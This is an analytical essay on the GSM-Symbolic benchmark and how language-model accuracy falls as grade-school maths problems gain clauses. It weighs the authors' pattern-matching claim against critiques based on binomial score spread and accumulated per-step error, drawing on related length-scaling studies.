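# Iman Mirzadeh and GSM-Symbolic: what falling accuracy on longer maths problems shows

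## How the problems were lengthened and what happened to the scores

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, made up of grade-school arithmetic problems written as short stories. It tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and write their answers one piece at a time. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues built it (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) to find out whether models' rising scores on school maths reflected better reasoning or something less, such as familiarity with the test. Iman Mirzadeh, the first author, is a senior machine learning researcher at Apple, which he joined in May 2023 after a PhD at Washington State University. Four of his five co-authors also worked at Apple, and the fifth was an intern there.

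In one experiment, Mirzadeh and his co-authors changed the number of clauses in the problems. As the problems got longer, nearly every model got fewer of them right, and the stronger models' scores varied more from one batch of problems to the next. They read this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Critics have replied that longer problems are harder for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes.

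### What the authors mean by reasoning

In the version of *GSM-Symbolic* published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) define logical reasoning as a human or machine agent's use of "logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". The word "novel" matters because without it, a system that had memorised a solution or imitated a chain of steps it had seen before would count as reasoning. They compare the distinction between reasoning and such memorising or imitation to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese gives correct Chinese replies by following a rulebook.

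They also tie the definition to length generalisation, the ability to apply familiar logical steps to larger inputs, and to the skills of breaking a problem into parts and combining steps into a solution. Adding clauses is a natural test of these abilities because a longer problem requires known steps in a combination the solver may never have seen.

Mirzadeh and colleagues call the alternative pattern-matching. In their account, a model searches loosely and probabilistically for the closest material in its training data and reproduces the steps it finds there, without working out the logic of the new problem. They grant that models can match fairly abstract patterns of steps, not just the exact words of a remembered problem. In support they cite earlier work, including a 2022 finding by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues that models do better on terms that occur more often in their training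 data.

Allowing for abstract patterns makes the hypothesis less precise than it appears. A sufficiently abstract pattern ("multiply each stretch of time by its rate, then add") is very close to what a schoolteacher would call knowing the method. A model could use such a pattern to solve a problem with new numbers, so a correct answer does not count against the hypothesis, and the case for it has to rest on how models fail. The definition also describes a process, but the benchmark records only whether the final answer is right, so any conclusion about reasoning needs a further argument linking the scores to that process.

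### From GSM8K to templates

GSM-Symbolic was built from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths word problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. GSM8K has 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the strongest models got about 95% of the test problems right.

Mirzadeh and colleagues distrusted those scores. The test problems had been public for three years, so the models' training data may have included copies. A fixed set of problems also gives only one score, which doesn't show how accuracy changes when the problems get slightly harder.

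Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. In one original problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. In the template, Sophie can have any common name, the nephew can become a cousin or a brother, and a program picks the counts at random from set ranges so that the parts add up to the total. Each draw gives a new problem with the same logic and a known answer.

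Mirzadeh's team made 100 templates from randomly chosen GSM8K test problems. Automated checks confirmed that the original numbers met each template's conditions and led to the original answer. The team then read ten generated samples per template by hand, and reread any problem that fewer than two models had solved. This last check guards against errors in the answer key, which would be indistinguishable from model errors in the scores.

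The numbers also got larger. In the Sophie template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so every generated version has a larger total and answer than the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the ranges somewhat to get enough valid problems, and that GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K.

Most models also scored lower on the base version, which keeps the templates at their original length, than on the 100 original GSM8K problems. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Extra length did not cause this drop, so the effect of length has to be measured from the base version rather than from GSM8K.

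### How the models took the test

For each version of the benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 problems from each of the 100 templates. They arranged these 5,000 problems into 50 sets, each with one problem from every template, so the sets contain the same 100 problems with different names and numbers. A model's accuracy on a set is the percentage of the 100 problems it gets right.

Mirzadeh and colleagues report the mean accuracy over the 50 sets and the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a set's accuracy typically lies from the mean. They call the standard deviation "variance", but variance is its square, so "spread" is a safer word for the figure they print.

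Each prompt began with an instruction to solve the problems step by step as an expert would, followed by eight worked examples and then the target problem with a cue to think step by step. In this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its working before it answers and can use that text as it works. The eight examples always came from GSM8K, so even on the longest version the model had only solutions to ordinary-length problems to imitate. The number of examples made no significant difference in preliminary trials.

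The models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next piece of text. Differences in scores between sets therefore come from the problems, not from random choices in wording. OpenAI's o1 models were an exception because their interface did not offer this setting.

The team tested 25 models. Twenty-one were open models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other four were closed models from OpenAI.

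### One phone call at four lengths

Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the length of the problems by editing the templates. GSM-M1 has one clause fewer than the base version, GSM-P1 has one more and GSM-P2 has two more. A clause here is a statement that the solution must use. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds statements that are irrelevant to the answer. The drop of "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract comes from GSM-NoOp, not from GSM-P1 or GSM-P2.

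GSM-Symbolic illustrates the changes with a problem about the cost of a 60-minute phone call. In the base version, the caller pays 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. GSM-M1 removes the price cut, so the whole call is charged at a flat rate. (Text copied from the paper has the same wording for both versions, probably because copying loses the strikethrough over the deleted sentence.) GSM-P1 adds a second price cut, to 30 cents a minute, 25 minutes from the start of the call. GSM-P2 adds a 25% discount on any bill above ten dollars.

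| Version | Working | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-M1 | 60 × 0.60 | 1 | $36 |
| Base version | 10 × 0.60 = 6; 60 − 10 = 50; 50 × 0.50 = 25; 6 + 25 | 4 | $31 |
| GSM-P1 | 10 × 0.60 = 6; 25 − 10 = 15; 15 × 0.50 = 7.50; 60 − 25 = 35; 35 × 0.30 = 10.50; 6 + 7.50 = 13.50; 13.50 + 10.50 | 7 | $24 |
| GSM-P2 | The seven steps of GSM-P1; is 24 more than 10?; 24 × 0.25 = 6; 24 − 6 | 10 | $18 |

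Each operation or decision counts as one reasoning step. A solver who multiplies by 0.75 at the end, instead of working out the discount and subtracting it, saves one step. Either way, a single clause adds two or three steps, and the two clauses added in GSM-P2 ("plus two") raise the total from four steps to nine or ten. Mirzadeh and colleagues say in a footnote that adding a clause does not always add exactly one step, and that a problem with several valid solutions has no fixed number of steps.

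The added steps also differ in kind. In GSM-P1 the solver has to notice that the second price cut counts from the start of the call, so the middle rate covers only 15 minutes. Someone who applies that rate to 25 minutes gets 26 dollars. In GSM-P2 the solver also has to decide whether the bill exceeds ten dollars, and no shorter version of the problem includes a decision like this. So when accuracy falls from one version to the next, we can't tell from the experiment whether the cause is more steps, harder steps, or both.

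### The scores

The table below gives mean accuracy for five of the 25 models. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o. Gemma2-27b-it comes from Google and Mistral-7b-v0.1 from the French company Mistral, and the number before the "b" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models date from 2024 or slightly earlier, and their results were revisited in a 2026 re-run of the benchmark.

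| Model | GSM-M1 | Base version | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 90.2% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 55.4% | 41.1% | 17.4% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy stays almost level until a second clause is added, when it falls six points. Mistral-7b solves more than half of the shortest problems but about one in eighteen of the longest. In this group, models that score higher on the base version keep a larger share of that score on GSM-P2: 93% for GPT-4o, 55% for Phi-3.5-mini and 13% for Mistral-7b.

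Mirzadeh and colleagues add that accuracy falls faster as difficulty increases. That fits three of the five models. Gemma2-27b-it, for example, loses 1.9, 7.6 and 17.3 points at successive steps. It does not fit GPT-4o-mini, which loses 10.6 points at the first added clause and 8.7 at the second. It also does not fit Mistral-7b, but that model's accuracy was already down to 17.4% before the second clause was added, which limited how much further it could fall.

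Harder numbers probably don't explain the lower scores on the longer problems. The answers in GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 have about as many digits as those in the base version. The team also tested two of the models on arithmetic without the word problems, using at least 1,000 cases for each operation and number of digits, and their addition and subtraction were nearly perfect up to four digits.

They also extracted the equations from the solutions of Gemma2-9b-it, a smaller Google model, and checked whether the two sides of each were equal. On the base version 98.3% of the equations were correct, and on GSM-P2 97.1%, while the model's final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. They conclude that arithmetic difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. This seems right about the size of the numbers, but an error rate of 2.9% per equation is not negligible in a solution that may contain ten equations,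 and the check does not show whether each equation was the right one to write.

### Oddities in the full table

The full table of 25 models needs careful reading. Seven of the models appear twice, once as a plain model trained only to continue text and once in an instruction-tuned form, trained further to follow requests. For five of the seven (Gemma 2B and 7B, Gemma2 2B and 9B, and Meta's Llama3 8B), the two rows show the same accuracy and spread on the base version, to the last printed digit. The figures differ between rows for the other two pairs, both from Mistral.

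The two Llama models also match on GSM-M1 and GSM-P1, although one solved 61 of the 100 original problems and the other 74. Two different models would be unlikely to produce these matches by chance. If the scores are correct, the plain Llama model did almost 14 points better on the altered problems than on the originals, which would be remarkable. It is more likely that someone made a copying error or entered one run in both rows.

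This helps explain some of the rows that break the trend. The plain Gemma2-9b's score rises from 71.2% on GSM-M1 to 79.1% on the base version, which has an extra clause. The instruction-tuned version also scores 79.1% on the base version, down from 84.4% on GSM-M1, so the plain model's row may well mix results from two models. The row for the plain Gemma-7b, whose score rises slightly from 25.6% on the base version to 26.0% on GSM-P1, has the same problem.

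The decline in accuracy does not depend on the doubtful rows. Without the plain model in each of the five matching pairs, 20 rows remain, each with three steps from one length to the next. Accuracy falls in 57 of those 60 steps. In the other three, GPT-4o rose half a point at the first step, o1-preview rose 2.7 points between the base version and GSM-P1, and one model's accuracy stayed at 1.5%.

The claim about spread is less well supported. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the variance increases consistently across all models, and it does for the six models whose results they plot by length. In the full table, however, the spread narrows between GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 in 13 of the 25 rows. Without those five plain models, it still narrows in nine of 20. One of the nine is Mistral-7b, whose spread falls from 4.82 to 2.55. All 13 rows have low scores on GSM-P2, none above 36%.

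### What the authors infer

Mirzadeh and colleagues think the wider spread in scores suggests that models find it much harder to search for and match patterns as problems get longer. They see the speed of the decline as evidence against formal reasoning, because accuracy seems to fall faster than linearly while the number of required steps rises linearly. Extra training on GSM-P1 did not improve one model's score on GSM-P2, so they suggest that more training data will not help language models reason better.

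## Whether the wider spread of scores is evidence of pattern-matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues take the growing spread as a sign that patterns get harder to match as problems get longer. They argue that a model that matches questions to similar training material may match some versions of a question well and others poorly, so its scores will vary even though the logic stays the same.

If that is right, the growing spread is evidence separate from the falling accuracy, but only if the spread could have stayed the same while accuracy fell. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) argue that it could not.

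### The spread that chance alone produces

Ivanova and colleagues treat each question as the toss of a weighted coin. The model answers correctly with some probability p, which is the same for every question, and one answer has no effect on the next. The number of correct answers in a set of N questions then follows the binomial distribution, whose variance is Np(1 − p). Dividing the count by N turns it into an accuracy, with a standard deviation of

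√(p(1 − p)/N)

For sets of 100 questions, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points when p, the chance of a correct answer, is 0.9. It rises to 4 points at 0.8 and a maximum of 5 at 0.5, then falls to 3 again at 0.1. So a model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% will show a wider spread even if it still solves problems the same way. Ivanova and her co-authors call the growth "a trivial consequence" of the lower success rate. They add in a footnote that the spread should narrow for a model whose accuracy starts below one half and keeps falling.

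The published figures allow a check. Each cell below gives the reported spread, then the spread from the formula for 100 questions.

| Model | GSM-M1 | Base version | GSM-P1 | GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.62 / 2.30 | 1.87 / 2.20 | 2.59 / 2.39 | 3.43 / 3.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.63 / 2.63 | 2.02 / 2.76 | 3.05 / 3.92 | 4.57 / 4.47 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 1.86 / 2.97 | 2.56 / 3.21 | 4.07 / 3.95 | 4.14 / 4.82 |
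| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.98 / 3.30 | 3.38 / 3.83 | 5.43 / 4.78 | 6.32 / 4.97 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 3.18 / 4.97 | 3.36 / 4.92 | 4.82 / 3.79 | 2.55 / 2.28 |

For both GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7b, the reported spread changes in the direction the formula predicts. It rises at every step for GPT-4o-mini and falls between GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 for Mistral-7b. The formula predicts that fall because Mistral-7b's accuracy was already far below one half.

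The same step is a good test of the formula across the full table, because accuracy moved towards 50% for some models and away from it for others. After excluding the five plain models with doubtful rows and one model whose accuracy did not change, the formula correctly predicts whether the spread widened or narrowed for all 19 remaining models. It widened for ten and narrowed for nine. If longer problems simply made the search for patterns more erratic, there would be no reason to expect the spread to widen when accuracy moved towards 50% and narrow when it moved away.

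### Where the formula misses

The formula matches the size of the spread less well than the direction in which it changes. The reported spread is below the formula's figure for all 25 models on GSM-M1 and the base version, but above it for 16 models on GSM-P1 and 20 on GSM-P2. Mistral-7b shows the mismatch most clearly. Between the base version and GSM-P1, its reported spread rose from 3.36 to 4.82, while the formula gives a fall from 4.92 to 3.79.

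The low figures on the shorter versions have a simple explanation, which Ivanova and colleagues themselves suggest. Some templates are harder than others, so a single p for all questions is wrong. Imagine a model that always solves 50 of the 100 templates and never solves the other 50. It scores exactly 50% on every set, so its spread is zero, although the formula gives 5 points. Real models are less extreme, but the principle is the same. If each template has its own success rate, the variance of the score is

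(p(1 − p) − V)/N

where p is now the average success rate and V is the variance of the success rates across templates. V can't be negative, so the coin-toss formula gives a ceiling.

That ceiling also applies to a pattern-matcher. Suppose a model solves the phone-call problem only when the prices are round numbers. It still has some overall chance of solving a randomly drawn version of that template, which is all the formula requires. Sensitivity to names and numbers can raise the spread towards the ceiling but not above it, provided the program draws the details of each problem independently.

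A spread above the ceiling therefore needs another explanation. Chance can explain a small excess, because a standard deviation estimated from 50 sets is uncertain by about a tenth of its value. GPT-4o's spread of 3.43, against a ceiling of 3.25, is within that margin. Phi-3.5-mini's 6.32, against 4.97, is harder to explain by chance.

A more likely cause is that the sets had fewer than 100 problems. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) used both longer versions in *Sleep-time Compute*, a study of having models think about a text before a question arrives. They count 5,000 problems in GSM-P1 but only 2,500 in GSM-P2. With 50 problems from each template, 2,500 would mean 50 templates, and so 50 problems per set. Halving the set raises the ceiling by about 41%. Phi-3.5-mini's ceiling on GSM-P2 becomes 7.03, and none of the 25 models exceeds its ceiling.

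It is uncertain whether the published GSM-P2 scores came from sets of 50 problems, because Mirzadeh and colleagues describe 100 templates and 5,000 problems for each benchmark, with no exception for GSM-P2. Assuming 100 problems per set, the reported spread for the 20 models without doubtful rows averages 69% of the ceiling on GSM-M1, 75% on the base version, 104% on GSM-P1 and 110% on GSM-P2. With 50 problems per set, the GSM-P2 figure drops to 77%, close to the base version's 75%.

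Lin and colleagues count 100 problems in each GSM-P1 set, which makes its spread hard to explain. The sets may have been smaller. For a training experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues used 50 GSM-P1 templates that they kept separate from the ones they tested on. If those 50 came out of the same 100, only 50 were left for testing, and the GSM-P1 spread would be 74% of its ceiling. This is a guess, but if it is right, the spread stays at about three-quarters of its ceiling from the base version upwards, and almost all of its growth comes from lower accuracy and smaller sets. If the sets did hold 100 problems, answers within a set must have tended to be right or wrong together, perhaps because the program drew large numbers for many templates at once. The extra spread would then come from how the problems were sampled rather than from the models.

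### The authors' reply

In an appendix added after the first version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they hold "a fundamentally different philosophical view of reasoning" from their critics. They argue that chance plays no part in whether an ideal reasoner solves a question. It should solve either the original and every version with different names, or none of them. Its score would then be the same on every set, giving a spread of zero whatever its accuracy.

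They illustrate this with a student who has mastered grade-school maths but no high-school maths, and who takes a test with ten questions of each kind. The coin-toss model with p = 0.5 gives an average of 10 correct answers and a variance of 5, so the student's score would typically be about two questions above or below 10. But the student always gets the ten easy questions right and the ten hard ones wrong, so the score is always 10.

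Mirzadeh and his co-authors looked at how far models are from this ideal, using problems in which only the names had changed. Gemma2-9b's chance of success differed from question to question, and it did not reliably solve the renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form. Other models behaved similarly. Mirzadeh and his co-authors grant that people also make slips, but they expect the variation to be extremely small on problems this simple, especially with scratch paper. They offer no measurements of people. They concede that they should have stated their assumptions more clearly in the original paper, and leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

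The reply makes a good case that some spread is worth noticing. A caller's name has no bearing on the cost of a phone call, and a solver that succeeds under one name and fails under another is not applying the method dependably. This doesn't establish whether the solver is matching patterns or reasoning in a way that small changes can derail. The student, though, is the extreme case of templates that differ in difficulty, which Ivanova and colleagues had already allowed for. Both sides accept that it is unrealistic to assume one success rate for all questions.

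The reply does not help explain why the spread grows with length. An ideal reasoner has zero spread at every length, and real models fall short of that on short problems as well as long ones. A wider spread on GSM-P2 shows that they fall further short there, but lower accuracy by itself allows a wider spread, and the names-only test used problems of the original length. A better test would be to rename the characters in GSM-P1 and GSM-P2 as well, then check whether, among templates that a model solves equally often, its answers are less consistent on the longer ones. That requires a record of which questions each model got right, and Ivanova and her co-authors note that the paper gives only totals.

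### A re-run of the base version

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 21 open models to see whether the drop in accuracy from the 100 original problems to the base version is larger than chance would produce. They did not test GSM-P1 or GSM-P2, so their results cannot show whether spread grows with problem length.

They used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that here gives each template its own baseline difficulty and so compares each original problem with its own rewritten versions. Tested individually, 8 of the 20 language models showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only the drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

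That is weaker support for a general drop than the original paper suggests, but it does not show that the other models held steady. With only 100 original problems, a moderate drop is hard to distinguish from chance. One Mistral model, for example, lost 6.7 points and still missed the threshold. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, but these results are not independent, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same questions.

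Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the base version tends to use larger numbers than the original problems. When they added number size to the regression, the drop stopped being significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers may therefore explain some of what looked like trouble with unfamiliar versions of a problem.

In their regression for Phi-3.5-mini, a template one standard deviation easier than average had about 18 times the average template's odds of a correct answer. Differences that large between templates should keep the spread of scores well below the coin-toss figure, and in the re-run the spread was below that figure for all 20 models.

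Some of the new scores differed widely from the published ones, by up to 27 points on the base version. Długosz and her co-authors suspect that the model files had changed since the original study. The pattern of the gaps suggests that duplicated scores in the published results are also a cause. The largest gap is for the plain Llama3 8B, whose published score was identical to that of its instruction-tuned version. In the re-run, the plain model scored 47.4% and the instruction-tuned one 69.9%. The next three largest gaps are also for plain models with duplicated scores. Outside the five rows with doubtful published scores, no score changed by more than about eight points.

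## Whether the falling accuracy is more than accumulated error

The spread of scores may follow largely from their average, but the fall in the average still needs explaining. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models do not reason formally, on the grounds that accuracy seems to fall faster than linearly while the number of required steps rises only linearly.

GSM-Symbolic notes in a footnote that a clause need not equal one step, which weakens the premise that the number of steps rises linearly. The same footnote says that what matters is how the scores evolve, not the precise numbers. But "faster than linear" is a claim about precise numbers, since it compares the size of each drop with the number of steps added, and the paper gives no step counts for the four versions.

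A straight line is also an odd standard for the decline in accuracy. A solver that never made mistakes would show no decline, and one that made occasional mistakes would not produce a straight line either. Mirzadeh and his co-authors make a similar point in their introduction, citing a 2023 argument by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of tokens (the pieces in which a model writes text) that have to be right.

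### What accumulated error predicts

Suppose a solver gets each reasoning step right with probability s, given that the earlier steps were right, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. This s is the per-step success rate. Accuracy on a problem with n steps is then s multiplied by itself n times:

sⁿ

With s = 0.95 and the phone-call problem's step counts of 1, 4, 7 and 10, accuracy is 95%, 81%, 70% and 60%. The solver loses 35 points although its method has not changed, and the calculation is the same whether that method is reasoning or pattern-matching. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same relationship as an "accuracy law" for ideal reasoning models, where n is the length of the shortest correct solution.

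The formula also predicts that, if every clause adds the same number of steps, accuracy should fall to the same share of its previous value each time (86% in this example), and so by fewer points with each clause. The table shows the share that five models kept, calculated from their published scores.

| Model | GSM-M1 to base version | Base version to GSM-P1 | GSM-P1 to GSM-P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
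| GPT-4o | 101% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 98% | 91% | 79% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 94% | 79% | 69% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 74% | 42% | 32% |

If the drop were only accumulated error, Phi-3.5-mini's losses should shrink with each added clause, but they grow from 5.5 points to 17.3 and then 20.0. Mistral-7b's last loss is smaller in points than the one before, but the share of its accuracy that it keeps falls every time. Of the 20 models without doubtful rows, 15 keep a smaller share with each added clause. The exceptions are two small Gemma models that already scored 6% or less on GSM-P1, the two o1 models, which stayed above 89% throughout, and GPT-4o-mini.

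So the decline speeds up even when measured against a fairer standard than the straight line GSM-Symbolic uses. For most of these models, it is wrong to assume a constant success rate with equal steps per clause.

### What could speed up the decline

The simplest way to keep accumulated error as the explanation is to drop the assumption that each clause adds the same number of steps. For Phi-3.5-mini, a constant success rate per step would fit the results if the clause added in GSM-P1 brought 3.6 times as many steps as the one removed in GSM-M1, and the second clause added in GSM-P2 brought 5.7 times as many. In the phone-call problem each clause brings about three steps, but other templates may differ. If this were the whole explanation, the falling accuracy would not support the paper's conclusion, because the models would be making ordinary slips at a constant rate on problems that grew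 faster than assumed.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. All the models faced the same problems, so if each had a constant success rate, two models with equal accuracy on one version should have equal accuracy on every version, however many steps the clauses added. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma2-27b-it come very close on GSM-P1, at 81.1% and 80.7%. On GSM-P2 they score 72.4% and 63.4%. A nine-point gap is too wide to put down to the half-point difference they started with. (One model may split the same solution into more steps than the other, which would soften this, but it would have to do so mainly on the longest problems.)

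Some steps may also be harder than others. The discount in the longest phone-call problem requires a comparison and a percentage, and a model that is good at multiplying prices may be bad at one of those. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a uniform error rate is the wrong model for text in general, because mistakes concentrate at a small number of important decisions. Their paper draws together other people's results and fits no curves of its own, but the idea suits word problems, where one misread phrase can matter more than five multiplications. Harder steps would support Mirzadeh and his co-authors' case only if they were hard because they are rare in training data, since a pupil who had not yet learned percentages would lose marks in the same place.

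The paper's argument would be strongest if the per-step success rate itself fell with length, so that a model handled a step worse in a long problem than in a short one. GSM-Symbolic defines reasoning to include applying known steps to larger inputs, which such a model would fail to do. Even so, the failure could come from losing track of a growing list of quantities, which isn't the same as copying solutions from memory.

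Averaging over easy and hard problems doesn't explain the acceleration, because it should have the opposite effect. As problems get longer, a model fails the hard ones first, so its remaining correct answers come increasingly from problems it finds easy, and the share it keeps should rise. However, part of the final drop, in the last column of the table, could reflect a different mix of problems if GSM-P2 used only half of the templates, as Lin and colleagues' count of its problems suggests.

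### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, turning the text into a series of operations and then carrying them out. They count only the first as reasoning. More clauses mean more operations, so accuracy would fall exponentially even if a model always chose the right operations.

To see how large this effect might be, they gave Phi-3.5-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct bare additions such as 147 + 562. Both made more mistakes as the numbers got longer. They used a regression on these results to estimate the chance of getting all three calculations in the toy-counting template right. For Phi-3.5-mini it was 82.1%, or about 94% per calculation. Ten calculations at that rate would reduce accuracy to 52%, not far above the 44.8% the model scored on GSM-P2.

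That would mean arithmetic errors explain nearly all of the fall in this model's accuracy, but the estimate is probably too pessimistic. It implies that calculation slips alone make 18% of answers to a three-step problem wrong. Phi-3.5-mini got only 18% of answers wrong in total on the base version, so none of its errors there could have come from misreading a question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues have better evidence on a different model, Gemma2-9b-it, because they checked equations it wrote in its solutions. On GSM-P2, 97.1% of those equations were correct, but the model's accuracy was 41.8%. Arithmetic errors alone are not enough to explain this, because at 97.1% correct a solution would need about 30 calculations to bring accuracy down that far, and grade-school problems do not have that many.

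Accumulated error may still account for a good part of the fall. If problems take four equations on the base version and ten on GSM-P2, as in the phone-call example, and any false equation ruins the answer, the measured error rates would take Gemma2-9b-it from 79.1% to about 63%, which is 16 of the 37 points it lost. In the same check, the share of correct equations in the one-digit group fell from 99.7% on the base version to 96.2% on GSM-P2. Longer problems may cause more errors in simple calculations, or they may just contain more awkward calculations, with decimals and percentages.

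Ivanova and her co-authors suggested giving models a calculator to separate the two jobs. Liu and Ran (2026) did essentially that in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. They built 2,000 word problems in which the length of the numbers (three to six digits) and the number of operations (two to six) vary separately. Problems with the same number of operations have the same arithmetic structure at every number length, so using longer numbers does not change the kind of problem.

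In one experiment, they trained three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model on the same 1,353 questions. One copy learned to write its working in ordinary language. The others learned to write a program, in Python or Lean, to do the calculations. The table gives accuracy on six-digit numbers for two of the copies, with 100 problems in each cell.

| Operations | Written working | Python program |
|---|---|---|
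| 2 | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 49% | 100% |
| 4 | 46% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 93% |
| 6 | 11% | 87% |

Doing the calculation for the model removed most of the decline here, which supports Ivanova and her co-authors. But six-digit multiplication is far harder than anything in GSM-Symbolic, so the experiment overstates how much arithmetic contributes to the decline there. The drop in accuracy from extra operations depends heavily on the numbers involved. With three-digit numbers and written working, the newer Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 99% to 87% between two and six operations, while with six-digit numbers it fell from 73% to 21%.

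Accuracy can fall on longer problems even when a model leaves the arithmetic to a program. Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, wrote Lean programs, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% at two operations to 19.5% at six, averaged over all number lengths. More than nine in ten of its programs still ran at six operations, so most of the failures were working programs that gave a wrong answer. With each added operation, the model kept 77%, 66%, 64% and then 69% of its previous accuracy. Apart from the higher first figure, this is close to the constant share that accumulated error predicts, though the mistakes here are in setting up the problem rather than in calculation.

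Liu and Ran kept a problem only if another language model could solve it, and more of the long problems failed that check. Their test therefore leaves out some of the hardest long problems and probably overstates the models' accuracy.

### Studies that measured the curve

GSM-Symbolic has only four problem lengths, too few to show in much detail how accuracy changes with length. For *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates grade-school problems with any number of operations. It links quantities in a network and turns the network into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. They tested 18 models on problems without irrelevant text, starting at two operations and adding more until accuracy fell below 5%.

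Most models' accuracy followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 100% at first, drops steeply and levels off near zero. For three models of very different ability, a sigmoid explained more than 98% of the variation on the middle of the three difficulty settings. A constant success rate would instead give a curve that loses percentage points fastest at the very beginning, with no flat stretch at the top.

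The published results for the hardest setting allow another test. If the success rate per operation were constant, accuracy would take 3.3 times as many operations to fall to 10% as to fall to 50%. GPT-4o first fell below 50% at 18 operations, so it should have fallen below 10% at about 60, but it did so at 30. Of the 18 models, 16 reached 10% earlier than predicted, though the two smallest did so only slightly earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had not reached 10% by 130 operations, and Jamba-1.5-Large declined more slowly than predicted.

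A limit on answer length can by itself cause a steep drop in accuracy. Zhou and his co-authors found this on their easiest problems, where models reached the limit before finishing, and they redesigned that part of the test.

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *LongProc*. They gave 23 models full instructions for six procedures, such as following a route through a list of connected cities, and asked them to write out every step. As the required output grew from about 500 to 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o's average score across the tasks fell from 94.8 to 83.4 to 38.1.

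Those averages could reflect accumulated error, so Ye and colleagues ran a second test on two of the tasks at the longest setting. They cut the correct output into four equal parts, gave the model the correct text of all the earlier parts and scored only the next one, which kept earlier mistakes from affecting the score. Accuracy still fell in the later parts. This is good evidence that the success rate falls with length, because the test measures something very like s. But the evidence comes from outputs of thousands of tokens, whereas a solution to a GSM-P2 problem takes only a few lines.

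Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, reach the opposite conclusion. They tested five models on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps, running 40 trials at each length, and fitted one constant per-step success rate for each model and task. They report that this explains over 90% of the variation on two of the tasks. On one of these, in which the model repeatedly updates seven variables, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted rate of 98.7%. That rate predicts 88% accuracy at 10 steps and 52% at 50, and the model scored 90% and 55%.

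The fit is worse than the summary suggests on the other task, which involves rotating and shifting a three-by-three grid. Claude's fitted rate predicts 48% accuracy at 10 steps, but Claude scored 25%. At 50 steps the predicted accuracy is under 3%, but Claude scored 10%. Its accuracy fell faster than predicted at first and more slowly later, the reverse of the pattern in GSM-Symbolic. With only 40 trials at each length, chance explains some of the mismatch, but not the 23-point gap at 10 steps.

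### Why the curves differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different parts of the accuracy curve. On a sigmoid, models keep nearly 100% of their accuracy with each extra operation at first, and that share falls towards a fixed value as problems get longer. The tail is therefore almost the same as the curve for a constant success rate, and the two curves differ mainly on short problems. Chapra and colleagues start at five steps, where some models are already close to zero. The better models in GSM-Symbolic start near the top of the curve, where a sigmoid's decline would be speeding up.

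The tasks also differ in what grows with length. The variable-updating task has seven values to remember whether it runs for 5 steps or 50, so the fortieth step is no harder than the fourth. Longer GSM-∞ problems have more text and more quantities to keep apart. LongProc's outputs also grow, and the model has to find its place in them. If a step gets harder as the amount to keep track of increases, a constant error rate per step should fit the variable-updating task but not the other two.

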